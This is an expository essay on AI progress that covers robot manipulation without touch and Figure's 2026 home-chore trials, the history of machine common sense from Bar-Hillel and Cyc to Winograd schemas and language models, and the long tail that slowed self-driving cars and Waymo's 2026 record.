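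People can also do delicate work without feeling the forces involved. For about two decades, surgeons stitched tissue through da Vinci robots that gave them no sense of force, and judged the tension by eye. But surgeons have handled objects all their lives and know from experience what a thread looks like when it is about to tear. Whether a network can learn this from video alone is an empirical question, and several groups have now tested it.

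### What robots could do in early 2026

Rivière and Denain went through the evidence task by task in February 2026, counting only robots that worked without human control. For handling objects, they found the following:

| Task | Stage | Closest result |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Regular commercial use | Over 99% reliable, in places designed around the robot |
| Folding basic laundry | Works in the laboratory | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
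| Tidying a bedroom | Works in the laboratory | Done in unfamiliar homes, but often not at the first try |
| Inserting small objects, such as keys | Serious limits in the laboratory | Keys turned in two locks, no test on others |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Serious limits in the laboratory | Plugs inserted only where they were easy to reach |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research | One type of plank put in place, with a person doing the screwing |
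| Cooking simple meals | Early research | A sandwich and an omelette, but no pasta or salad |

The robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain consider speed a smaller obstacle than transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Few demonstrations tested it. Poor transfer may not matter in a factory, but people won't want to retrain a home robot whenever they buy something new, such as a duvet.

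Brooks had pointed to fifteen challenges that Holson proposed as a humanoid "Olympics", all within the ability of an eight-year-old. The robotics company Physical Intelligence then attempted some of them, and its robot opened a lockbox and a door with a key. Holson called this "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". So a robot can do at least some precise work without touch. But it took about five times as long as a person, and it turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that the company had trained it on those particular locks. Across the Olympic tasks, the robots succeeded about 52% of the time.

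CATL, a Chinese battery maker, has put humanoid robots to work plugging connectors into battery packs. The connectors are on flexible cables, which are hard for robots to handle because they sag and twist. The company claims 99% reliability at human speed. If the claim is true and the robots pay for themselves, Brooks's forecast of more than ten years has already failed, although plugging in connectors is a very small part of what hands do. On the other hand, one of the best warehouse robots, Amazon's Vulcan, does use touch. It has force sensors and can handle a bag of sweets as well as a book, and Amazon introduced it as its first robot with a sense of touch.

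High scores on robotics tests can be misleading. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* calls most of the generalization shown by earlier models "largely superficial". Most tests changed the look of the scene slightly but kept the same robot, kind of task and layout, and performance dropped sharply when the changes were bigger. On the standard tests, models without large-scale robot pretraining did at least as well as models with it, so a good score may only mean that a model has memorized the examples. Qwen's own model came first among general-purpose systems on RoboChallenge, a test with real robots, by a relative margin of 20%, which could mean a score of 60 against 50 or 12 against 10.

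### Helix 2.5 in thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced the company's plan to train robots on human video about a week before Brooks attacked that plan. At that point, the company reported that robots trained only on such video had learned to navigate cluttered rooms, which takes no skill with the hands. A year later, it had results for household chores. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced on 17 September that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work in them without any new training.

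The model in the trial, Helix 2.5, was first trained on Index, a collection of videos that people upload through an app. In early September, 35 minutes of new video were arriving every second, according to *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet ifanr (爱范儿). That is about 50,000 hours a day, more than Qwen's entire training collection, although Figure still has to remove duplicates, cheating and other unusable material. The company had paid contributors $15 million and planned to spend over $1 billion on data and computing in the next year.

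Figure ran 140 trials for each of three chores. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore within the time limit and nobody had to step in for safety.

| Chore | What the robot had to do | Successes out of 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Place the pillows and spread the cover properly | 94 (67%) |
| Folding towels | Fold four towels and put them all in a basket | 87 (62%) |
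| Tidying a living room | Put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 (40%) |

That makes 237 successes in 420 trials, or 56%. A robot that handled 94% of toys correctly would clear a floor of fourteen only about 40% of the time, even though toys look easier than towels.

Figure calls these results "zero-shot", a term for doing something without specific training. According to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an account of Figure's write-up in the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology (腾讯科技), the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robots, but Figure had trained Helix 2.5 on each chore elsewhere and used a separate, fixed version of the model for each one. An AI model and then human reviewers checked that the objects did not appear in that training data. Even so, moving a learned skill into an unfamiliar house is the kind of transfer that Rivière and Denain had rarely found.

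Figure also trained a second model with the same design and chore examples but without Index, and it succeeded in about 9% of trials. Since the two models differed in nothing else, the human video almost certainly caused the improvement. But the comparison favors Index, because the second model started from random weights. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a network already trained on pictures and text, as many robot models do. A comparison with that sort of model would show how much Index adds to the usual method. Independent work by Wang and colleagues gives the general idea some support. They trained models on human video and robot recordings, and found that this helped mainly in unfamiliar settings. Human video exposed the models to more of the world, while robot recordings taught them which commands they could carry out.

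Figure thinks that more video will bring steady progress. It trained models on four amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest, and each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement. Extrapolating from the three smaller runs gave the largest run's error almost exactly. However, slightly better predictions of movement may or may not help a robot finish more chores. An eightfold range is also too narrow to forecast with much confidence the effect of the hundredfold increase that Figure plans.

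*Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), reports that two competitors criticized Figure's results. Tony Zhao, who runs the household-robot company Sunday Robotics, said that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization, and that Figure's robots failed nearly half the time. Sunday's own system had folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%, but each of its trials involved one garment, while Figure's robots had to fold four towels in a row. Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon, said the results proved that learning by imitation does not generalize, because a system that generalizes works every time in a new place. By that definition almost nothing generalizes, including people. Zhao's objection is much stronger, since a robot that leaves toys on the floor in 60% of its attempts still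 needs someone to check the room.

The trial counts against Brooks's argument but isn't decisive. The robots evidently learned something about handling bedding and towels from videos that contain no information about touch, and they could apply it in homes they had never entered. Brooks gave little hint that he expected this. But Holson had said that a robot could manage these kinds of chores without touch. Figure's robots also have more than vision to work with. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* lists fingertip touch sensors and palm cameras among the inputs to the earlier model, and the same type of robot, Figure 03, took part in the trial. It is unclear how much Helix 2.5 relies on the touch sensors. A fairer test of Brooks's claim would have robots handle a box of matches or a shirt with small buttons, with the touch sensors on for some trials and off for others.

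### The rest of the housework

Newman published his list of obstacles about two weeks before the trial. He advises people to ignore demonstration videos, because a video may show the only success in a hundred attempts, in a carefully arranged room, with awkward moments edited out. Figure addressed much of this concern by publishing its failures and about four hours of footage. It is harder to judge how carefully the rooms were arranged. GeekPark's reporter thought they still looked like thirty well-lit show homes, and ifanr's reporter noted the lack of everyday clutter, such as a charging cable lost in the sofa or Lego on the carpet.

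Several of Newman's obstacles hardly came up. The robots did not have to use a tool, tighten a bolt in a cramped space or flip an omelette. They did recover from some of their own mistakes. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which a robot missed the last object on the floor and tried again from another angle. But Newman also means surprises that change the plan, such as a stuck bolt, a rotten vegetable, or a child who runs into the kitchen. Cooking a meal or plumbing a bathroom takes many more steps than folding four towels, and the later steps depend on how the earlier ones turned out.

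The robots also had very little to work out about what people wanted, because every toy in every home went into the basket. Newman points out that a useful household robot would have to know where the family keeps things and how they like their meals, or notice that an elderly resident is walking differently today. It would also need the judgement to leave a half-built Lego castle where it is.

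## What became of the problem of common sense?

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), the Israeli logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that no computer would ever reliably translate the sentence "The box was in the pen". In his example, little John has been looking for his toy box and finds it. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a playpen, and many languages have a different word for each. Anyone who knows English picks the playpen at once, because a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen. But the story doesn't mention sizes, and no dictionary or program of the time contained them.

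Machine translation had started from a more hopeful idea. In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that a machine could work out a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this worked only for intelligent readers. A program that relied on neighbouring words might translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but get "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong, because the neighbouring words are the same in both.

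When his colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge, he said they were asking for a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

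Bar-Hillel also warned against judging progress by how much ambiguity a program had removed. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settled all but four of the words, and those four had three possible translations each, only $3^4 = 81$ renderings would remain, and the job would look nearly finished. He expected the rest to take many times the effort already spent, and a few percent never to be solved. He wanted translation services to stop waiting for full automation and employ human editors.

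McCarthy thought a machine could have the knowledge that Bar-Hillel considered out of reach. In the late 1950s he proposed a program, the "advice taker", that would store its knowledge as sentences of logic and deduce what to do from them. In his main example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport, and the program deduces that the first step is to walk to the car. When McCarthy presented the paper at a conference, Bar-Hillel said in *Discussion of the Paper* that it belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He asked why the answer wasn't to call a taxi or cancel the flight, and how a machine with millions of facts in its memory would pick out the few that mattered. McCarthy answered that he had never meant the example as a practical problem. He said that even such a small example raised the conceptual difficulties, and that solving them would make it easy to move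 on to more complex examples.

### The frame problem and the qualification problem

Small examples turned out to be difficult enough. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described what they called the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules. After you paint an object, it has the colour you painted it, and after you move an object, it is in the place you moved it to. Suppose a red object is in the house, and you paint it blue and then move it to the garden. A program with only those two rules can deduce that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

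A programmer can add one rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour and another that painting it doesn't change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a program with $M$ actions and $N$ properties needs nearly $M \times N$ such rules. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is almost 100,000 rules. Some of them would also occasionally be wrong, for instance when someone moves the object into a pot of paint.

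People seem to rely instead on a single default, that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Ordinary logic can't express this because it is monotonic, which means that adding facts never removes a conclusion, whereas a conclusion drawn by default has to be withdrawn when an exception turns up. Researchers invented logics that allowed for exceptions, but these had their own problems. In a famous example from 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at a turkey. The obvious conclusion is that the turkey dies. But the logic also allowed a story in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the turkey lives, since each story contains one exception to the default. It took until about the 1990s to find solutions good enough for researchers who work with logic.

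The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing everything that could prevent an action from working. McCarthy (1980), in *Circumscription*, used the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Someone can always add to the list. McCarthy imagined giving a person the old puzzle of getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a two-person boat. The person suggests walking to a bridge, since nobody said there wasn't one. When you rule out bridges, he proposes a helicopter. When you give up and tell him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

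McCarthy's remedy was to write one rule with a blank in it:

$$\text{boat}(b) \land \neg\exists x\ \text{prevents}(x, b) \rightarrow \text{can cross}(b)$$

In words, if $b$ is a boat and no $x$ prevents its use, then $b$ can cross the river. The program assumes that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from its facts. If it has no facts about a leak, it concludes that the boat can cross. If someone adds that the boat leaks, and the program has a rule that leaks prevent the use of boats, it withdraws the conclusion.

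This solved the problem of the sea monster, but somebody still had to write the rule about leaks and every other fact that might matter. It also left Bar-Hillel's question about relevance unanswered. When a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, it has to update its record of where the cup is, and of where the spoon is if there was one in the cup. It shouldn't waste time reconsidering the date or the colour of the teapot. A programmer could write rules for what is relevant in each context, but then the robot would need further rules to recognise the context. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this regress would never end.

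### Cyc

In 1984 Douglas Lenat left a professorship at Stanford to write down common-sense facts. His project, Cyc, was to be an expert system for everyday life, with the common sense that other expert systems lacked. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives some assertions his team had entered by hand: you have to be awake to eat, you can't remember events that haven't happened yet, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, although half a table isn't a table.

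The Cyc team wrote each assertion in a formal language based on logic, and an inference program combined them. To save work, they preferred general rules. Cyc had about a thousand occupations, and the team replaced up to a million rules like "surgeons are rarely masons" with one rule that two occupations are usually unrelated unless one is a kind of the other. They treated nearly every assertion as a default and filed it under the contexts where it held. For example, people can usually see each other's noses, but not in total darkness. At first the team also gave each assertion a numerical certainty, but they stopped because dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The later version compared arguments for and against a conclusion.

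Lenat planned for people to enter only the first million assertions by hand. He thought a machine had to know a good deal before it could learn from text, and he expected Cyc to start reading and learning for itself in the mid-1990s. By 1995 the team had spent about 100 person-years and entered about a million assertions, and Lenat had "very high" hopes for the next ten years.

Twenty-one years later, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a company called Lucid was bringing Cyc to market, partly because of what Lenat called its "doneness". After he died in 2023, the obituary *Douglas B. Lenat* reported that Cyc had taken more than 2,000 person-years of work and contained more than 25 million rules. Those figures suggest that Cyc never learned to read as he had hoped. A million assertions in 100 person-years is 10,000 per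 person-year, and 25 million in 2,000 person-years is 12,500. The counts are rough, and the team may not have counted rules the same way throughout, but if Cyc had started to teach itself, the second rate ought to be far higher than the first.

Cyc worked as software. An early prototype checked databases for violations of common sense, such as an employee recorded as hired before she was born. Cycorp, the company Lenat founded, supported itself for decades. But its known commercial products did much the same jobs as other companies' database and search tools, and Cycorp didn't enter Cyc in the public tests that other AI researchers used, so it is hard to say how much common sense Cyc had. In *Cyc*, a self-described obituary for the project, Liu puts the cost at $200 million and finds no evidence of general intelligence. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, the psychologist Gary Marcus is kinder, arguing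 that researchers still have to do what Lenat tried to do, even if they don't do it his way.

### Winograd schemas

Lenat had supported his case for Cyc with two sentences: "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", and the same sentence with "advocated" in place of "feared". Changing one word changes who "they" are. The computer scientist Terry Winograd had published a very similar pair in 1972, and in 2011 Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed using such pairs as a test of common sense. He called them Winograd schemas. The best-known one goes like this:

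- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence "it" is the trophy, and in the second it is the suitcase. People hardly notice the ambiguity, because they know that a thing has to be smaller than its container. They need the same knowledge to understand the example of the box and the pen. The grammar is identical in both sentences about the trophy, so it gives no clue. Counting words shouldn't help much either, because "trophy" is not much more likely than "suitcase" to appear near "big", and a program that always picks the same noun gets exactly one of the two sentences right.

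At first the schemas were as hard as Levesque had hoped. At a contest in 2016, the best program got 58% of the questions right, while guessing would have got about 45%, since some questions had more than two possible answers. No program reached the 90% needed for the second round, so the organisers never held it. Three years later, a language model trained on about 40,000 similar questions reached 90% on the standard set of schemas. People usually score between 92% and 97%.

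Few researchers concluded that machines now had common sense. Mitchell warned in 2021 that many language tests let machines learn shortcuts, statistical patterns in the questions that lead to the right answer for the wrong reason. Some schemas had this weakness. If a sports car passes a mail truck because "it" was going faster, a model can choose the car because texts often describe sports cars as fast. A model that practises on thousands of similar questions can also learn the habits of the people who wrote them. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave credit only when a model got both halves of a pair right, and scores fell sharply. This is a sensible way to mark the test because a model that relies on sports cars being fast will fail the other half, which says "slower". Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped run the contest, later wrote with other researchers about the schemas'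 defeat, and treated it partly as a lesson that a single narrow task can be a poor measure of intelligence.

### How a model learns what nobody wrote down

The programs that beat the schemas had learned mostly by predicting text. Given the words "She dropped the glass on the stone floor and it", a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the next word in the original text is "shattered" and the model gave it a probability $p$, the training procedure counts the error as $-\ln p$, which is about 4.6 when $p$ is 1% and about 0.7 when $p$ is 50%. Backpropagation then corrects the weights, and the procedure repeats this for trillions of words.

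A model can't predict text well by memorising sentences, since most long sentences have never occurred before. It does better if what it learns from glasses falling on stone also helps with plates falling on tiles, and if it makes a different prediction for a glass that lands on a carpet. The weights come to reflect the fact that glass is brittle and carpets are soft because this reduces the prediction error, so nobody has to state these facts.

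Lenat had pointed out that no book, not even one for children, tells readers that they have to be awake to eat. But writers take it for granted. People in stories wake up before they have breakfast, and someone who falls asleep at dinner rarely keeps eating in the next sentence. A model has to learn this pattern to predict such stories well. What people leave out can still mislead it. For example, writers mention black sheep more often than white ones because readers expect sheep to be white.

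Bar-Hillel and Lenat were both right that language depends on knowledge of the world. Lenat was wrong to think that statistics couldn't supply it, and that a machine needed a million hand-written facts before it could learn from text. Language models start with random weights and no facts, although they then need far more text than any person could read in a lifetime. Weaver's idea also looks better than it did in 1960. Today's models use thousands of neighbouring words, and their weights supply the knowledge that Bar-Hillel said those words lacked. At each step the network calculates how much each earlier word should influence the next prediction. It learns how to do this in the same training, without a list of rules for what is relevant.

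It took about sixty years from Bar-Hillel's paper to get this far, and almost none of the knowledge in Cyc went into it.

### Does common sense need a body?

Language models have never handled physical objects. Many researchers think this matters because people learn what objects do by pushing, lifting and breaking them, and understand the words afterwards. On this view, called embodied cognition, thinking depends on having a body that perceives and acts, and a system without one can only imitate people who have one.

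Mitchell, who is sympathetic, cites evidence from the brain, language and studies of child development. The brain structures that control thought have rich connections to those that control the senses and movement, and abstract thinking seems to use the brain's maps of the body. Everyday language is full of physical metaphors, such as grasping an idea or falling behind with work. In 2021 she compared deep networks to a brain in a vat, because they take in data without ever acting on the world, and she counted common sense among the things nobody yet knew how to give a machine.

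This is good evidence about how people acquire common sense, but much weaker evidence that there is no other way to acquire it. People blind from birth learn a great deal about colour and sight from conversation, including that you can't see through a wall and that ripe bananas are yellow. Their case isn't conclusive, because they have bodies and other senses, but it shows that language can convey knowledge the listener could not have got first-hand.

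Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that intelligence doesn't require a body but does require grounding, meaning a consistent link between symbols and something outside them. They define intelligence by four abilities: having goals, predicting, understanding cause and effect, and learning from experience. Language models show that prediction needs neither a body nor grounding. They argue that the other three abilities need grounding because an agent has to tell better states from worse ones and find out what its actions change, but that it could do this on the internet. They imagine a program told to earn a certain amount of money. It writes software, offers it for sale, and changes its plans based on what people buy, with a human helping with steps such as identity checks.

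Researchers disagree about whether text alone can provide grounding. The traditional view is that a system can't learn what symbols refer to just by manipulating them. Others reply that models trained on text form internal representations of space and time that correspond to the real world. Ma and Narayanan leave the question open because their argument doesn't depend on the answer.

Their conclusion is plausible for intelligence as they define it, but it does little to settle the question of common sense. They answer the objection about physical intuition mainly by saying that a program can be intelligent without it, which doesn't help if you want a machine to know what happens to a full cup when someone bumps the table. They add that a system could in theory learn such things from images, and cite networks that learned simple physical concepts from visual data, but they concede that a body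 may be "the only tractable way" to do it. So the disagreement about everyday physics is largely about how hard it is to learn without a body, and how much of it people have already written down or filmed.

### Which failures remain

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, collected some of ChatGPT's mistakes from that year. It answered that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. It also gave wrong answers when asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe, and whether skateboard wheels would work as well if they weren't round. Lenat and Marcus proposed joining language models to a system like Cyc, which can show every step of its reasoning. Developers mostly relied on larger models and more training instead, and leading models now answer questions this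 simple easily. They also handle Bar-Hillel's pen example. A model could have memorised that answer, because the example appears in many texts about AI, but models also handle new sentences of the same kind.

Trick questions stayed hard for AI models for longer. In one example from SimpleBench, a 2024 test from the YouTube channel AI Explained, a woman puts ice cubes into a pan while it is frying an egg. The question gives numbers for each minute, as in a school arithmetic problem, and asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The answer is none, because they melt. Nine people averaged about 84% on the test. The best model scored about 42% in autumn 2024 and about 76% a year later.

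Models did well on written tests of social understanding somewhat earlier. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with about 1,900 people, and it did at least as well as they did at recognising hints and predicting what someone with a false belief would do. It did worse than they did at noticing when a speaker had unknowingly said something tactless. Further questions suggested that GPT-4 could work out what the speaker probably didn't know, but tended not to give a definite answer. The tests used short written stories with one point to notice, which are much easier to follow than a family argument.

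Models had more trouble judging physical events on video. In 2025 researchers at Meta published IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing while it is behind something else. The models did little better than guessing, while people made almost no mistakes. This may no longer be true, given how fast scores on BabyVision rose in the first half of 2026.

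The ice-cube question shows a different weakness from the one Lenat set out to fix. If you ask a model directly whether ice cubes survive in a hot frying pan, it will answer no. When it gets the longer question wrong, it has the fact but doesn't use it, because everything else in the question suggests arithmetic. Bar-Hillel raised a similar problem in the 1950s, when he asked McCarthy how a machine would pick the facts that matter out of millions. Trained networks usually pick the right ones, and people make mistakes too, but nobody can yet predict which harmless-looking question a model will get wrong.

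## Why does a working demonstration take so long to become a dependable service?

A chatbot that miscounts ice cubes does little harm, but a car that makes one strange mistake in a million miles may kill someone. Engineers had a vehicle that could drive itself along a motorway by the late 1980s, yet it took more than thirty years before the public could ride in one with nobody at the wheel.

In 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns and his team had a five-tonne van drive itself on the Autobahn near Dingolfing. It reached 96 km/h on a stretch free of obstacles, according to Dyna-Vision, a website about Dickmanns's work. About sixty European companies and universities then joined a seven-year research project that included vision for cars.

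In July 1995 two researchers from Pittsburgh, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, or 98%. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) explains that their program, RALPH, found the middle of the lane from painted lines, road edges, ruts and even the car in front. It failed on new roads without markings, in low sun and in shadows. The 98% also covers only steering, since the researchers worked the accelerator and brake themselves, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!*

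Dickmanns responded that November with a drive of more than 1,600 km from Munich to Odense in Denmark, in a car that controlled its speed as well as its steering. Its longest stretch without a human taking over was about 160 km, according to Dyna-Vision's *A.3.8 Long distance drive VaMP 1995*. The safety driver still decided when to change lanes because the car had no rear-facing camera. The team wanted to add colour vision, among other improvements, because German roadworks have yellow lines beside the usual white ones and the car saw only in black and white.

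DARPA later held a series of races for driverless vehicles. In 2004 it offered $1 million for a vehicle that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best one got stuck after about seven miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a similar course. In 2007 the entrants had to drive through a mock town among other moving cars and obey traffic rules, and Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, won.

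In 2015 the car-parts company Delphi sent an Audi 3,400 miles across the United States. *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip* (Durbin, 2015) reported that the car drove itself 99% of the way and that people took over only in very tricky places, such as a construction zone. That figure was about one percentage point higher than RALPH's twenty years earlier, but Delphi's car handled much more of the driving task, so the share of miles is a poor measure of progress.

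### The promises for 2020

In 2015 The Guardian ran a headline saying that from 2020 readers would be permanent backseat drivers. Business Insider expected 10 million self-driving cars by then, and several carmakers planned to start selling them that year. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Teslas with full self-driving software within a year. Mitchell, who collected these predictions, found in 2021 that none had come true. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews twenty predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and all eighteen failed.

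Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, did open a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Brooks points out that the meaning of "self-driving" had changed by then. People had imagined a family car that would take them anywhere without human help, but they got a taxi that covers part of a city and can call on remote staff when it can't handle a situation.

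### The long tail

RALPH steered for 98% of its 2,850 miles, but a person had to steer for the other 50, or one mile in 57. By Waymo's analysis of police records, human drivers on city streets where Waymo operates have a crash that kills or seriously injures someone about once every 4.8 million miles (0.21 per million miles). Most of the 50 miles surely wouldn't have ended in such a crash if RALPH had been left to steer. But if even one in a hundred had, RALPH would have had a serious crash every 5,700 miles, more than 800 times as often as human drivers.

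Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who spent about five years at Tesla, describes progress in self-driving as a "march of nines" in Dwarkesh's October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In his experience, every nine takes the same amount of work. RALPH needed help on one mile in 57, which is fewer than two nines, while one serious crash in 4.8 million miles is between six and seven. If each takeover counts as a serious failure, then by Karpathy's rule RALPH's makers had done about a quarter of the work needed to reach that lower rate.

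Improvement is this slow because of the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common. In one such situation in 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi dragged the pedestrian along the road. Cruise had been the leading service in the city, but General Motors suspended it that year and closed it in 2024.

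Some invented numbers show how the tail works. Suppose a car can't yet handle these situations:

| Kinds of situation | How often each kind occurs | How often one of them causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once in 1,000 miles | Once in 100 miles |
| 100 | Once in 100,000 miles | Once in 1,000 miles |
| 1,000 | Once in 10 million miles | Once in 10,000 miles |

Fixing the ten common kinds removes about nine-tenths of the failures. Removing nine-tenths of the rest means fixing a hundred rarer kinds, each of which a test car meets once every 100,000 miles on average. On these numbers each nine takes far more work than the last, so Karpathy's rule is optimistic. It can hold only if one fix covers many situations (a network that learns to avoid a mattress in the road may also avoid a sofa) or if the developer keeps adding cars. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and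 September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That is enough to meet a once-in-10-million-mile situation about three times. Pomerleau and Jochem would have had to cross the country about 3,500 times to meet it once.

Proving that a car is safe also takes longer as the car gets safer. If a car drives $n$ miles without a serious crash, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its true rate of serious crashes is below about $3/n$ per mile. Human drivers have about one serious crash every 4.8 million miles, so showing that a car is no worse takes about $3 \times 4.8$ million, or 14 million, miles without one. Waymo (2023) announced its first million driverless miles that February, with two collisions of the kind people would normally report to the police. Human drivers would have had about 0.2 serious crashes in that distance,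 so it was too short to show much about how often Waymo's cars have them.

### Twenty steps at 97%

Jobs with many steps have a similar problem. If a job has 20 steps, each step works 97% of the time, and one failure spoils everything, the chance of success is

$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

To succeed 99% of the time, each step needs a reliability $p$ for which $p^{20} = 0.99$:

$$p = 0.99^{1/20} \approx 0.9995$$

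Before people can rely on a machine that works roughly half the time, the failure rate of each step has to fall about sixtyfold, from 3% to 0.05%. The same calculation applied to Figure's household robots, which had to put away every toy to pass.

The calculation assumes that every mistake is final. If the machine detects each failure and gets one more try, a step fails only when both tries do, which is $0.03^2$, or 0.09% of the time, and the whole job succeeds 98% of the time. Detecting mistakes can therefore help as much as a large improvement in skill. A robot can shake out a badly folded towel and start again. A car can't undo a collision, but on a city street it can often stop before one happens and ask for help.

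### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo's cars request help from remote staff, who look at the camera images and tell the car what to do, usually without driving it. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that people believed this happened every few miles. Hubbard reports a much lower rate in California, about one stop for remote help every 200 miles, although that figure may leave out questions that staff answer while a car is moving.

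Waymo has about 4,000 cars and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Brooks wrote in August that Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 in San Francisco alone, but Bloomberg estimates that it has just over 1,200 there (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). The company carries passengers in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*) and gives more than half a million rides a week.

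Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone killed or seriously injured | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

The top row represents about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal government, and it weighted the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer serious injuries. Waymo is almost certainly much safer than the average driver on the streets it covers.

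It is harder to tell whether Waymo's cars also prevent deaths. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so at that rate only about three deaths would be expected even in 271 million miles. The cars also keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of those miles were driven by a system that no longer exists.

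A service can also be safe without being dependable. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for remote staff to confirm. The cars came to more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the staff couldn't keep up with the requests, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Remote help works well when cars need it one at a time, but in a blackout hundreds need it at once.

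Roadworks are still a problem. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get round police cars slowing the traffic, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing, but on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and banned it. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, as it had in May after similar incidents. After the May suspension it made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but Sataua reports that the cars kept entering construction zones.

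Dickmanns's van could drive on an empty motorway in 1987, but Waymo didn't offer freeway rides to passengers in California until November 2025, and a year later it had to withdraw them. A motorway is a good place for a demonstration because it has no pedestrians or junctions, but it is probably a worse place for a car that stops when it can't work out what to do. Waymo's excellent safety record doesn't address the regulator's complaint, because its comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets.

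### Brooks's four time scales

In August 2026 Brooks argued that technologies develop on four time scales, and that people make wild predictions because they confuse them.

| Time scale | How long it takes | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research ideas | 10 to 20 years to a solid laboratory demonstration, sometimes far longer | Neural networks, about 60 years |
| Hype | No set length, but it can spread within a year | Advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco buses, absent in mid-2025 and everywhere a year later |
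| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for machines | Self-driving cars, from 1987 to a still tiny share of traffic |
| Economic change | More than 50 years of deployment at scale | Electricity in homes, shipping containers |

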